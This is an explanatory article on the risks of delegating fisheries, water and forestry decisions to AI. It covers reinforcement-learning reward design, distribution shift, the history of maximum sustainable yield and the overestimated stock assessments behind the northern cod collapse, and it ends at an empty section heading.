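# Risks of delegating fisheries, water and forestry management decisions to AI systems

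## How quotas, water releases and timber harvests are decided, and where AI enters

Fish breed, trees regrow, and rain and snowmelt refill reservoirs, so people can keep taking from all three as long as they do not take too much. Public agencies, and in forestry often private companies, decide how much to take. They revisit the decision every season or every few years, and at a dam sometimes every hour. Mathematical models have guided many of these decisions for decades. More recently, some of the numbers have begun to come from machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Delegating a decision to AI means giving such a system some part of this work. The risk depends a good deal on which part, and on how soon anyone would notice a mistake.

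### The management loop

Fisheries, water and forestry management all follow the same cycle. Someone measures the resource, nearly always by sampling it, and analysts use the measurements to estimate its present state. A decision rule, which is any fixed procedure that turns observations into an action, converts the estimate into a quota, a release or a harvest plan, though a committee often decides part of this by judgement. Then boats fish, a gate opens or a crew fells trees, which changes the resource before it is next measured.

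The loop is at its most formal for pollock in the eastern Bering Sea, off Alaska. Managers treat these fish as one stock, a population with its own catch limit. Each year scientists combine surveys, catch records and the ages of sampled fish into a stock assessment, a statistical estimate of the stock's trend and size, usually measured as biomass, the total weight of the fish. *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2026), the federal rule in which the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) sets the limits, describes the next steps. A team of specialists reviews the assessments, and a scientific committee then recommends an overfishing limit and an "acceptable biological catch". The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, a regional body, recommends a total allowable catch (TAC), the legal limit for the year, and NMFS approves it. None of the TACs for 2026 exceeds the acceptable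 biological catch.

KUCB's *Federal fisheries managers hold Bering Sea pollock catch steady* (2025) reports that the Council recommended a catch limit of 1.375 million tonnes of Bering Sea pollock for 2026, the same as the year before. A government shutdown had stopped the assessments due in late 2025, so the scientific committee used the 2024 assessments, along with newer survey results and catch reports. National Fisherman's *NMFMC sets 2026-27 groundfish TACs for Alaska waters* reported that the limit stayed nearly flat despite a 30 percent drop in pollock biomass. The Council's executive director said the scientists thought the existing buffer was sufficient, and pointed to a cap of two million tonnes on all Bering Sea groundfish combined. The pollock limit therefore depends partly on biology and partly on how the cap is divided among species, and an AI system that took over the decision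 would need to handle both.

Dam managers make decisions on a shorter timescale. At many American reservoirs that serve both flood protection and water supply, the US Army Corps of Engineers writes a manual that sets the highest lake level it allows on each date of the year. The limit is lower in the wet season to leave room for floodwater. When a storm raises the lake above the limit, the Corps directs operators to release water until the level is back down, but no faster than the river below can safely carry it. When the lake is below the limit, a local water agency typically decides how much water to send to farms and towns.

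Forestry decisions are slower than those for fisheries or water. In British Columbia the chief forester, a provincial official, sets an allowable annual cut for each management area, normally at least once every ten years. Analysts project how the area's trees will grow under different rates of cutting, and the chief forester weighs those projections against wildlife, water and other claims on the land. Companies with cutting rights then plan which stands to fell and when, and they need provincial permits before felling them.

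### Why mistakes are slow to show and hard to undo

Nobody sees the whole resource, so its size has to be estimated. In fisheries, a trawl survey catches a tiny fraction of the fish, and the rest of the estimate comes from a statistical model with its own assumptions. NOAA's *Discussion paper for CIE review of the eastern Bering Sea walleye pollock*, written for an outside review of the pollock assessment, illustrates how much those assumptions matter. When analysts gave less weight to the bottom-trawl survey, the estimates of spawning biomass and of young fish joining the stock changed considerably. When they took the natural death rate from a model that includes several species, the estimated number of young fish rose and the estimated near-term spawning biomass fell.

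The resource also takes time to respond to management decisions. Fish that hatch this year will be caught some years from now, and a planted conifer may stand for decades before anyone cuts it. By the time the result of one decision is visible, managers have made many more, and the weather has varied too. The people who chose a rule may leave their jobs before anyone can tell whether a poor result came from the rule or from bad luck.

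Some ecosystems change abruptly when conditions pass a threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model of an ecosystem under slowly worsening conditions, such as rising temperature, measured on an arbitrary scale. The ecosystem declines only a little until conditions reach about 0.215, then drops suddenly to a much poorer state. It recovers only if conditions fall all the way back to 0.165. A manager who watches only the gentle decline gets little warning, and must then do far more to restore the ecosystem than would have been needed to prevent the drop.

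Fishery managers cannot retry a decision from the same starting point. An annual quota gives them one trial a year, whereas an engineer can crash a simulated robot ten thousand times. If a stock collapses, the damage carries over into later years, and the stock may not recover.

### Learning from examples and learning by trial

Most machine learning in these sectors is supervised learning, in which a model learns to match inputs to answers that people have already supplied. One example is estimating the age of pollock. A fish's ear stone, or otolith, forms rings much as a tree does, and trained readers count them under a microscope. NOAA Fisheries' *Scientists Identify More Efficient Means to Determine the Age of Fish* (2023) describes a replacement in which an instrument shines near-infrared light on the otolith and records how much it absorbs at each wavelength. A model then uses these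 measurements, along with biological and environmental data, to estimate the fish's age, but not how many fish to catch. Scientists trained and tested the model on 8,617 otoliths collected between 2014 and 2018. A reading takes 30 to 50 seconds, less than a tenth of the time the old method takes.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does produce a decision rule. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator (a computer model of the fishery, reservoir or forest). After each action, the simulator returns the new state of the resource and a score. Over thousands or millions of steps, the program becomes more likely to choose actions that led to high scores. If a simulated stock collapses, the simulator resets and training continues. The resulting rule, called a policy in machine-learning papers, gives an action for each observation, such as a quota for each estimated biomass.

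The formula that produces the score is the reward function. Training looks for the rule with the highest expected total,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in year $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the reward is simply tonnes caught and $\gamma$ is 0.95. A tonne caught twenty years from now then counts for about 0.36 of a tonne today. Suppose too that the stock grows by only 3 percent a year, however large or small it is. A tonne left in the water becomes 1.03 tonnes next year, and those count for about 0.98 now, so the highest-scoring rule is to catch everything at once. Nothing has malfunctioned in that case. Real stocks grow faster when they are thinned, and fishing costs rise as fish become scarce, both of which soften the result, but the choice of $\gamma$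 remains a decision about future fishers, and it sits inside what looks like a technical setting.

Tonnes caught is a proxy objective, a measurable target used in place of what managers want, and the two can diverge. Managers may want a living for coastal towns and food for seabirds, but the catch is far easier to measure. Proxies were in use before AI. One is maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that a model predicts a fleet could take indefinitely under constant conditions. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches so thoroughly for ways to meet its target that it tends to find any gap between that target and what managers intended. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, who favour RL, raise this concern themselves, asking what happens if "we have selected an objective that unexpectedly causes damaging behavior".

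In management strategy evaluation (MSE), fisheries scientists write several candidate harvest control rules by hand and test each one on many simulated versions of the fishery before managers adopt any. A harvest control rule turns an estimate of the stock into an allowed catch or an exploitation rate (the share of the biomass caught in a year). Reinforcement learning (RL) automates both the writing and the testing of candidate rules. With either method, the quality of the rule is limited by how well the simulations represent the real fishery.

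Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in which a model is used differ from those in its training data or simulator, and it can make the model less reliable. Kühn, Cayetano and colleagues (2024) report two cases in their review, *Machine Learning Applications for Fisheries*. A model that had learned to age Greenland halibut from Norwegian otolith images needed special adaptation before it could handle Icelandic images of the same species; simple preprocessing was not enough. Models that predict where Pacific anchovy and sardine live lost considerable accuracy when researchers tested them on a marine heatwave. The second case is more worrying for management because managers most need to know where the fish have gone during a heatwave.

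Laboratories can test for some ordinary shifts, such as a change of operator or instrument. In the minutes of CARE (2026), a group of fish-ageing laboratories in the United States and Canada, the laboratory in Newport, Oregon, reports that it had seven staff scan the same otoliths on one instrument. It then scanned several species on two instruments to compare the results before putting the second into routine use.

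### Four levels of delegation

The share of the decision that a system takes matters more than its sophistication. At level 1 it estimates the state of the resource, at level 2 it recommends an action, at level 3 it sets a default that takes effect unless people override it, and at level 4 it acts by itself.

Most deployed systems estimate or recommend. Near-infrared ageing, which estimates the age of fish, is already in routine use. The Alaska Fisheries Science Center told CARE that it had produced 4,600 near-infrared ages for eastern Bering Sea pollock in about a year and plans to produce only near-infrared ages for that stock. The same report mentions three retirements and work lost to short staffing, so the method's appeal is obvious. But the model learned from ages supplied by human readers, and a laboratory that stopped making new human readings would save money but lose the most direct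 check on whether the model has drifted.

*Satellite-Surface-Area Machine-Learning Models for Reservoir Storage Estimation* (2025) describes an operational deployment at Loskop Dam in South Africa, where models estimate the volume of stored water from satellite measurements of the lake's area. Forest managers also use models to estimate timber volume from airborne laser scans.

In their review, Kühn and colleagues found this kind of estimation throughout fisheries science. Neural networks, the layered models behind most recent AI, identify and count fish on conveyor belts and use the positions ships broadcast to classify them as fishing or travelling. Their reliability varies widely. In one study of halibut otolith images, a network got the exact age right in 29 percent of cases and was off by one year in another 38 percent. Fish counts on trawlers are less accurate when fish overlap, as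 they usually do. In Australian waters, a global vessel classification misclassified other boats as longliners and so overstated the fishing pressure on sharks in some regions. Kühn and colleagues warn that bias in a fully automated sampling system can grow as it passes into stock assessments and then into management.

If a harvest control rule sets the quota at 20 percent of estimated biomass, and the estimate is 650,000 tonnes when the true biomass is 500,000, the quota is 130,000 tonnes. The fleet then takes 26 percent of the stock while every document records 20 percent. The estimating system's error passed directly into the quota, although no one had delegated the quota decision to it. An estimate that feeds a fixed rule therefore influences the decision more than its place at level 1 suggests. Drought restrictions at the Edwards Aquifer in Texas similarly depend on whether spring flow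 or groundwater crosses a regulatory threshold. *Predictors and Orchestrators* (2026), which presents a prototype forecasting system for the aquifer, therefore treats average accuracy as an insufficient test. A forecast can be accurate on most days and wrong on the few that trigger restrictions.

EcoCast, a tool for swordfish fishers, belongs at level 2. Its models learned from past records how swordfish, and the turtles, sharks and sea lions that fishers want to avoid, relate to satellite measurements such as sea temperature. It publishes a daily map that colours each cell by the predicted ratio of wanted to unwanted species, and captains choose where to go. Dispatch software in the Chinese city of Ningbo likewise advises dam operators. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are starting to be used in advisory roles too. A working group at NCEAS, an ecological research centre in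 California, is testing whether they can help fisheries managers analyse interviews and public comments. Its members say that faithfully modelling what stakeholders think is "remarkably challenging" even for the best models, and they have the researchers who collected the interviews check the output.

Level 3 has a working precedent in the southern bluefin tuna fishery, where the quota comes from an agreed formula that was designed by people, not learned by a system. At level 4, conventional automatic control already moves gates on some irrigation canals, using fixed engineering formulas. Kühn and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns its own rules, as largely a theoretical exercise in fisheries management, without real-life implementations. They add that machine learning of any kind is still rare in stock assessment and management.

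Their review appeared in late 2024, and a more recent conference abstract, *Integrating AI into fisheries management to improve socio-ecological decision making* (Hunter, 2026), points to the same gap. Hunter cites a literature review that sorted AI applications by the part of fisheries management they serve and found few in "control", the rules and measures that directly influence fishing. Hunter's explanation is that research has concentrated on technical performance and paid little attention to whether the public would accept the result. That is plausible, but a simpler reason is probably also that quota rules take longer to evaluate. Judging one may require ten years of catches, whereas an otolith model can be checked against a second reader the same afternoon.

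## Maximum sustainable yield: how a simple model became a legal target

Fisheries managers had a formula for how much to catch long before machine learning. Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) comes from a one-line model of population growth, and governments began writing it into treaties in 1949. The conservation group Oceana (2014) calls MSY the bedrock of many of the models managers use to set quotas. MSY is also fisheries' longest trial of managing towards a single calculated number.

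### Where the number comes from

A small fish population adds little weight in a year because it has few parents. A crowded one also adds little, because food and space run short. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst put both facts into one equation. If $X$ is the biomass of the stock, its yearly growth is

$$G(X) = rX\left(1-\frac{X}{K}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the carrying capacity, the biomass the stock would reach if nobody fished it, and $r$ is the intrinsic growth rate, the rate at which a very small stock grows. Growth is zero when there are no fish and when the stock is at $K$. The slope of the curve is $r(1-2X/K)$, which reaches zero at $X = K/2$, so growth peaks at $rK/4$ when the stock is half its unfished size. A fleet that keeps the stock at that size and takes exactly the stock's growth each year is catching the MSY.

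Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace the idea of maximum sustainable yield to work by Baranov in 1918 and Hjort in the 1930s. The American biologist Milner Schaefer turned it into a working fisheries model in 1954.

A stock with $r = 0.4$ and $K = 1{,}000$ tonnes has an MSY of 100 tonnes a year, reached when the stock is at 500 tonnes. The table compares two harvest control rules that target that point: a fixed quota of 100 tonnes and a fixed share of 20 percent of the stock.

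| Stock (tonnes) | Growth in a year | Change with a quota of 100 tonnes | Change with a share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 84 | −16 | −56 |
| 500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 | 99 | −1 | +9 |
| 300 | 84 | −16 | +24 |
| 100 | 36 | −64 | +16 |

### A fixed quota and a fixed share

The fixed quota balances growth only at 500 tonnes. If one bad winter reduces the stock to 450, growth is 99 tonnes, the fleet still takes 100, and the stock keeps falling. The shortfall equals $(r/K)(X-K/2)^2$, which is tiny near the middle of the curve and increases as the stock shrinks. From 450 tonnes, the stock takes 25 years to lose the next 50 tonnes and only 20 more to lose the remaining 400. A survey accurate to within 10 percent would barely detect the decline in the first two decades.

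A slightly smaller quota is much safer. At 90 tonnes a year, growth balances the catch at two stock sizes, about 658 tonnes and about 342. Any stock above 342 tonnes moves towards 658, so reducing the catch by a tenth leaves a wide margin for bad winters. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries (MPI) gives managers similar advice in its *Operational Guidelines for Harvest Strategy Standard* (2011). It notes that giving up a relatively small amount of yield keeps the average biomass well above the MSY level, and that fish cost less to catch when there are more of them.

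A fixed share corrects itself. If the fleet takes a share $h$ of the stock each year, the stock settles at

$$X^{*} = K\left(1-\frac{h}{r}\right).$$

The share of the stock that gives the MSY when caught is $r/2$, or 20 percent here. At 450 tonnes, the fleet takes 90 tonnes while growth adds 99, so the stock recovers.

This rule depends on a yearly estimate of the stock, and persistent overestimates shrink the stock. If the estimates are always 50 percent too high, the fleet takes 30 percent of the actual stock each year, and the stock settles at 250 tonnes and yields 75. If the estimates are always double the truth, the fleet takes 40 percent, which equals $r$, the stock's maximum growth rate, so the stock declines toward zero. A stock that starts at 500 tonnes falls to 100 after twenty years. Persistent overestimates contributed to the collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland.

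Estimates that are too low do less harm. If the estimate is half the true value, the fleet takes 10 percent, the stock settles at 750 tonnes, and the yield is again 75 tonnes. The fishers lose as much catch as they do when the estimate is 50 percent too high, but the stock is three times as large. A manager who doesn't know which way the estimate is wrong therefore has good reason to aim for less than 20 percent.

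### How the State Department adopted MSY

Wilbert Chapman, an ichthyologist from the University of Washington, became the US State Department's first fisheries attaché in 1948. The fishing industry had lobbied for the post and for Chapman. *The Tragedy of Enclosure* (Finley 2007), a history of American fisheries policy, describes industry demands that were hard to reconcile. Salmon companies wanted Japanese boats kept out of Bristol Bay in Alaska, while tuna companies wanted open seas off Latin America, where governments had begun to claim wider waters. The crowded cod and haddock grounds of the Northwest Atlantic also needed some kind of regulation.

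Chapman found one principle that served all three purposes. The US Policy on High Seas Fisheries, which he announced in December 1948 and the State Department printed the following month, set the goal of producing the most food from the sea "on a sustained basis year after year". If a fishery was below its maximum, there was room for more boats, so a coastal state had no grounds for keeping Americans out, and American tuna boats could keep working off Latin America. If it had reached its maximum, the countries already fishing there could turn newcomers away, so the Japanese could be refused entry to Bristol Bay.

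The scientific support was a single curve showing catch rising and then falling as fishing increased. Finley points out that its axes had no numbers and that Chapman cited no data or formal references. Chapman's surviving letters show no attempt to ask other scientists what the goal should be. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph*, add that Chapman never explained why the curve should be bell-shaped. In 1949 the United States signed a treaty with Mexico in January, a convention for the Northwest Atlantic in February and one with Costa Rica in May, all with MSY as the goal. Schaefer published the equations five years later. Longhurst, in *Mismanagement of Marine Fisheries*, concludes that the rapid acceptance of MSY was "almost entirely politically motivated".

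Finley and Oreskes (2013), in *Maximum sustained yield*, argue that the State Department was concerned about warships as well as fish, because countries that could restrict fishing boats in their waters might go on to restrict warships too. In 1955 the United States organised a conference in Rome, which voted to make MSY the goal of international fisheries management. Michael Graham, Britain's chief fisheries scientist, objected. He had argued since 1943 that fisheries without limits become unprofitable, and wanted restrictions in place while scientists studied their effect. The decision went from Rome to the UN's International Law Commission in 1956 and into the law of the sea two years later, according to Finley's article in The Solutions Journal.

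The resulting rule put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted less fishing. Boats could carry on until scientists showed that a stock was overfished. A management record reprinted by Caddy, of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, shows how long that could take. In 1965, scientists advising on a herring stock in the Northeast Atlantic noted a large decline, assumed it had a natural cause, and expected that no regulation would increase total landings. Restrictions on catching young herring followed in 1971. By 1975 the scientists had confirmed that the stock had collapsed, and commercial fishing was banned a year later.

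### Larkin's five objections

Peter Larkin, a fisheries biologist at the University of British Columbia, made the best-known case against MSY in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977). He compared the doctrine of MSY to a religious movement, in a line that Levinton quotes in *Is Fisheries Policy at Odds with Managing Marine Ecosystems*. Larkin's paper raised five objections, and later work has strengthened most of them.

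Larkin thought fishing for the maximum put stocks at too much risk. Heavy fishing removes the older fish, and a stock with few age groups depends on the next good breeding year. Caddy cites a study of North Atlantic cod and haddock in which annual landings exceeded what the new fish could replace 70 to 80 percent of the time. Fleets were relying on fish that survived from a few very good breeding years. The model does not include good or bad years, so a quota based on average conditions can be far too high during a run of poor ones. If $r$ in the worked example drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the most the stock can add in a year is 75 tonnes, and a quota of 100 tonnes shrinks the stock whatever its size.

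The MSY calculation also leaves out differences in productivity between places. Suppose the 1,000 tonnes are two separate populations of 500, one with an $r$ of 0.6 and the other with 0.2. The average is still 0.4, so the manager sets the share at 20 percent. The faster population settles at 333 tonnes and the slower one dies out. Pauly and Froese describe something close to this in orange roughy, a deep-sea fish whose populations live on separate seamounts. Managers added the populations together to calculate one MSY, and many of the spawning groups collapsed. Pauly and Froese see the same mistake in the Antarctic krill fishery, whose managers put the catch at about 0.3 percent of the unexploited biomass. They base that figure on all the krill in Antarctica, though the boats fish only some local populations.

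Larkin also complained that the calculation leaves out every species except the one being caught. *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment* tests the effects of this omission in computer models fitted to long-term data from a wide variety of ecosystems. Fishing each species at its own MSY rate generally made the simulated ecosystems deteriorate badly and lose top predators in particular. There aren't enough small fish to supply their maximum catch and also feed the larger fish.

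The model measures the catch but not the cost of landing it, and near the top of the curve the last few tonnes are expensive. In the worked example, a fleet that takes 15.5 percent of the stock instead of 20 percent lands 95 tonnes instead of 100, with about 22 percent less fishing. It also leaves 612 tonnes in the water instead of 500. Sidney Holt, one of the founders of modern stock assessment, made this argument in a graph he sent to the European Commission in 2015.

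Finally, Larkin considered MSY too open to political pressure. Managers facing an industry with boats to pay for can find reasons to set a higher quota. Caddy describes how managers hesitated to move far from the previous year's over-optimistic quota, so quotas followed catches downwards but rarely fell low enough to stop the decline. This objection applies to any quota, though, and a more complicated target would give lobbyists more to argue about.

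### From target to limit

In the most influential reply, the fisheries scientist Pamela Mace argued in 2001 that managers should still calculate the exploitation rate that produces MSY, but treat it as an upper limit and aim for less. Pauly and Froese explain that if managers aim at the MSY level and succeed, the stock will be below it about half the time.

The UN's 1995 agreement on fish that cross national boundaries had already moved in this direction by requiring management strategies to keep the risk of exceeding limits "very low". New Zealand had gone further in the 1980s when, according to Longhurst, it adopted a policy of setting constant catches at two-thirds of the calculated MSY. In the worked example, this gives a quota of about 67 tonnes. The stock then settles near 789 tonnes and can recover from any level above 211 tonnes. The British scientist Ray Beverton later suggested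 that the same level of fishing might have prevented the crash of Iceland's summer-spawning herring in 1968.

Treating MSY as a limit addresses much of Larkin's concern about risk and cost, and it leaves more fish for predators. It does not specify how far below the limit to fish, and some commitments still describe the MSY level as the goal. In *The Illusion of MSY*, Kell and Fromentin (2006) cite the European Union's promise to maintain or restore stocks by 2015 to levels that can produce MSY. According to Pauly and Froese, the EU's 2013 fisheries law sets the target biomass above that level.

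Pauly and Froese also defend the original model. They once thought it too simple, but changed their minds after applying newer statistical methods to hundreds of stocks. Early users plotted catches against fishing effort and drew a parabola through the points, which assumed that every stock had already reached equilibrium. The newer methods estimate the values of $r$ and $K$ that best explain how the biomass changed from year to year, given the catch.

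Pauly and Froese object mainly to how other scientists changed the curve. In 1969 Pella and Tomlinson added a parameter that lets the peak move away from half the carrying capacity. One of their curves puts the peak at about 12 percent of carrying capacity, and a version that Fox published in 1970 puts it at 37 percent. A stock at 40 percent of its unfished size is therefore overfished according to Schaefer's model but healthy according to Fox's. Pauly and Froese write that agencies in several major countries adopted MSY levels of 30 to 40 percent while appearing to rely on a model under which such stocks are overfished.

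Pauly and Froese are right that an adjustable curve is easy to abuse, but this does not prove that the symmetrical one is correct. Nothing in biology requires growth to peak at exactly half the unfished size. Models that follow fish by age also often put the peak at 30 to 40 percent, which Pauly and Froese argue is because fleets catch too many fish too young. Their advice to keep commercial stocks near 60 percent of their unfished size is sound under either curve, since it gives good catches under Schaefer's and a larger safety margin if the true peak is lower.

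### Three faults with different remedies

Arguments about MSY often mix up a wrong model, a wrong objective and a political choice presented as science. A fishery can have any one of these problems without the others.

Fish stocks do not always behave as the model's equation predicts. Longhurst cites a study of 16 fish populations that looked for the link between crowding and growth on which the theory depends. The study found a statistically significant link in nine populations, weaker signs of one in four, and none in the other three. Carrying capacity also changes. Pauly and Froese accept that it has shifted radically for many stocks as the sea warms and fishing removes predators, and they suggest splitting long records into stable periods. Even a correct equation can mislead if the data come from a growing fishery. The first boats catch fish that accumulated before anyone fished there,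 so their catches look more sustainable than they are. Caddy found that industrial fisheries took about a decade to go from half the MSY to the full amount in the 1960s but only around two years in the 1970s, which left little time to notice the mistake. Better data and statistics can at least partly correct such faults.

Better estimates of $r$ and $K$ cannot fix a wrong objective, because a manager who knew both exactly could still starve seabirds or put small boats out of business while landing the maximum tonnage. The choice to count only the total catch is older than MSY. *The Overfishing Problem* (Ferguson-Cradler, 2021) describes how the German biologist Friedrich Heincke argued in 1894 that it mattered little if small-scale fishers were catching less, because the public was interested only in overall production. A reinforcement-learning rule rewarded for tonnes caught would also count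 only the total, however good its model of the fish.

The United States tried to broaden the objective in its 1976 fisheries act, which replaced MSY with "optimum yield", a catch that also reflects social and economic aims. McEvoy calls this standard slippery and ill-defined next to the seemingly objective MSY, and a vague goal is harder to enforce. *Food for thought* (Rindorf, Dichmont and colleagues, 2016) explores a middle course, "pretty good yield", which accepts a range of fishing rates that come close to the maximum. This works because the yield curve is fairly flat at the top. In the worked example, catching any share of the stock between about 15.5 and 24.5 percent yields at least 95 tonnes, so managers can choose a rate within that range for the sake of jobs or predators. The stock is 612 tonnes at the bottom of the range and 388 at the top, so the lower half is safer.

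MSY has some scientific basis, since the logistic model existed before Chapman used the idea and scientists have since fitted it to hundreds of stocks. Oreskes therefore goes too far in concluding, in *A Historical Analysis of U.S. Fisheries Science, Development and Management, 1945-1995*, that it has none. But Chapman's curve could not justify the policy attached to it. Whether fishing should continue until someone proves harm, and whether Japanese boats belonged in Bristol Bay, were questions about who should bear the risk and who should get the fish. A better curve would not have changed the politics of 1949. Governments that disagreed with the American answers had to argue against what looked like a biological finding.

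## Northern cod and the errors in counting fish

Northern cod, the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, supported a fishery for about five centuries. The stock collapsed even though by the 1980s it had yearly assessments, a scientific advisory committee and a cautious catch target. According to The Independent's *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?*, its spawning biomass fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes in 1992, the year Canada closed the fishery. Scientists still disagree about the cause, but most accept that the assessments of the 1980s overestimated the stock.

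### How the quota came to depend on catch rates

European factory trawlers drove catches to a peak in the 1960s, and catches then plummeted. In 1977 Canada declared an exclusive fishing zone and largely removed the foreign boats, then subsidised a fleet of its own. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) recounts how that fleet carried on overfishing. Optimistic forecasts encouraged the fleet's expansion and left the region with more boats than the stock could support.

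Each year federal scientists estimated the stock and calculated the catch that would remove about 20 percent of the fish large enough to catch. The fisheries minister then set the total allowable catch (TAC). Because the scientists calculated the catch as a fixed share of the estimated stock, any overestimate raised the share of the actual stock that the fleet took.

The scientists estimated how many cod hatched in a given year had been alive earlier by adding up those caught at each age and an allowance for natural deaths. This method works well for fish hatched fifteen years ago, since nearly all of them have died and been counted, but badly for fish hatched four years ago, because most are still alive. To estimate the younger fish, the scientists needed separate evidence of abundance. They had a trawl survey by research vessels and the catch rates of commercial trawlers, measured in tonnes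 per hour of fishing.

Catch rates are cheap to collect, but skippers don't sample the sea at random. They go where the fish are, and cod gather in dense schools even when few remain. Boats also get better sonar and nets. One way to write the relation between the catch rate $U$ and the biomass $B$ is

$$U = qB^{\beta},$$

where $q$ is a constant that reflects how efficient the boats are. If $\beta$ is 1, the catch rate falls in step with the stock. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a stock that shrinks to a quarter of its size still gives half the old catch rate. Scientists who assume that $\beta$ is 1 would then believe that half the fish remain, twice the true number.

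In 1989 a revised assessment found that the fleet had been taking far more than the intended share. Fishing at the target rate would have meant a quota of about 125,000 tonnes that year. The minister judged such a deep cut too damaging to the industry and set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. The counting error was known by then, and the decision to keep fishing was political. When the moratorium came in 1992, the government expected it to last two years, but it lasted until 2024.

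Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, found no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size, the $\beta$ in the equation above, was a significant factor in the collapse. He tried other relations and re-estimated the historical stock from the research surveys alone. Using commercial catch rates had raised the estimates in some years. The usual lesson from the collapse is that scientists trusted the trawlers' catch rates too much, but the story about schooling fish and clever skippers explains how catch rates can mislead better than it explains why this stock collapsed.

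### Fishing or a harsher sea

Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes the cod's decline before 1992 and slow recovery since then mostly to natural deaths. It points to changing water temperatures and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. In 2019, the fisheries scientists George Rose and Carl Walters ran the department's data through a different model and found that fishing had played a substantially greater role. They suggested that foreign fleets had caught cod without reporting it and that Canadian crews had thrown small fish overboard. Rose and two other colleagues argued that natural deaths on the scale the department proposed would be unprecedented for a fish with the cod's life history.

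The data cannot easily show whether missing cod starved or were discarded dead by a crew, because both leave the same gap in the next survey. The analyst has to decide how to divide the missing fish between the two causes. That decision affects current quotas, because a manager who attributes the losses to natural causes has less reason to restrict boats. It also affects the estimate of the stock's size. The Independent reports that the department put the 2015 stock at 500,000 tonnes, while Rose thought about 310,000 was closer.

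Schijns and colleagues fitted a simple growth model to 512 years of catches. They assumed, as the department's model did not, that a stock below a quarter of its unfished size grows more slowly than the ordinary logistic curve predicts. If they are right, the overfishing of the 1980s also helps explain the poor growth afterwards. The department has since added capelin to its cod assessment. Oceana Canada's *Fisheries Rebuilding Success Indicators 2025* (2025) notes that capelin are projected to stay at 16 percent of their pre-collapse level in the near term.

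Fishing and environmental change are compatible explanations for the cod collapse. A quota that a productive stock can sustain becomes overfishing when food runs short, as Rose himself argues. The assessments of the 1980s failed to detect either the overfishing or the food shortage in time.

### Looking back at 230 stocks

Edgar, Bates and colleagues, in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), checked whether the error made with northern cod also appeared across 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. Nobody knows the true biomass of any of these stocks, so they took 756 estimates of biomass at the time from older assessments and compared each with the most recent assessment's estimate for the same stock and year.

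The older estimates were 11.5 percent too high on average, measured as a share of each stock's historical maximum. Half were either less than 0.90 times or more than 1.32 times the later figure, and 8.5 percent were more than double it. The errors also depended on the state of the stock. According to a statistical model that Edgar and colleagues fitted to the comparisons, an estimate revised fourteen years later falls by half for a stock at a tenth of its maximum and rises by 23 percent for a healthy one. Bias was also greater where the sea was warming quickly and where the data series was short.

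Most of the error was in the latest year of each assessment, the year that determines the quota. Edgar and colleagues call the result phantom recoveries. Suppose a stock stays at 100,000 tonnes for a decade. An assessment in the fifth year gets the earlier years right but overestimates the fifth by 30 percent, so its graph rises to 130,000. An assessment in the tenth year corrects the fifth-year figure to 100,000 but overestimates the tenth by the same amount. Managers have now seen two apparent recoveries in a stock that never grew. GEOMAR's *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024) gives North Sea sole as an example, with recoveries in 2018 and 2021 that later proved not to exist.

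If the same bias persists, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed to below a tenth of their maximum, rather than the 13 shown in current assessments.

Other fisheries scientists objected at once. Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth called the findings "invalid" (Saving Seafood, 2024), partly because the later assessments used as a benchmark may be just as wrong. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington replied that many managers already correct for past errors. If earlier estimates were 30 percent too high, for example, an analyst can divide the new one by 1.3.

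Cadrin's objection has some force. Edgar and colleagues sorted stocks into overfished and sustainable according to the latest assessment. If that assessment is too low by chance, the stock is more likely to land in the overfished group, and its older estimates will look too high by comparison. The reverse happens in the sustainable group. Random error alone would therefore produce some of the contrast between the two groups. Edgar and colleagues also sorted the stocks by their condition five years earlier, and the results changed little. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model's errors tend to carry over from year to year.

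But noise of that kind cannot explain the average overestimate across all 230 stocks, because calculating that average does not involve sorting them. The later estimates also draw on more data, since more of the fish in question have been caught and counted by then, as with the older fish in the cod assessments. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) found a similar pattern in New England groundfish, where overestimated abundance was the largest reason that catch targets were too high. It is therefore fairly certain that the error tends toward overestimation, at least for these well-studied stocks, but its size in depleted stocks is less certain. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) acknowledges that scientists have reached no consensus on how common the bias is.

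In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, Froese and Pauly (2024) blame the models. Standard assessments can have more than 40 parameters. Analysts must set several of these by judgement, and Froese and Pauly argue that the usual settings make depleted stocks look more productive than they are. They recommend using simpler models and, when an estimate is very uncertain, setting the quota from the lower end of its range. Edgar and colleagues propose a "red team" of independent analysts who work out the pessimistic case. All of this advice would also apply to an estimate from a neural network.

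### The western Baltic dispute

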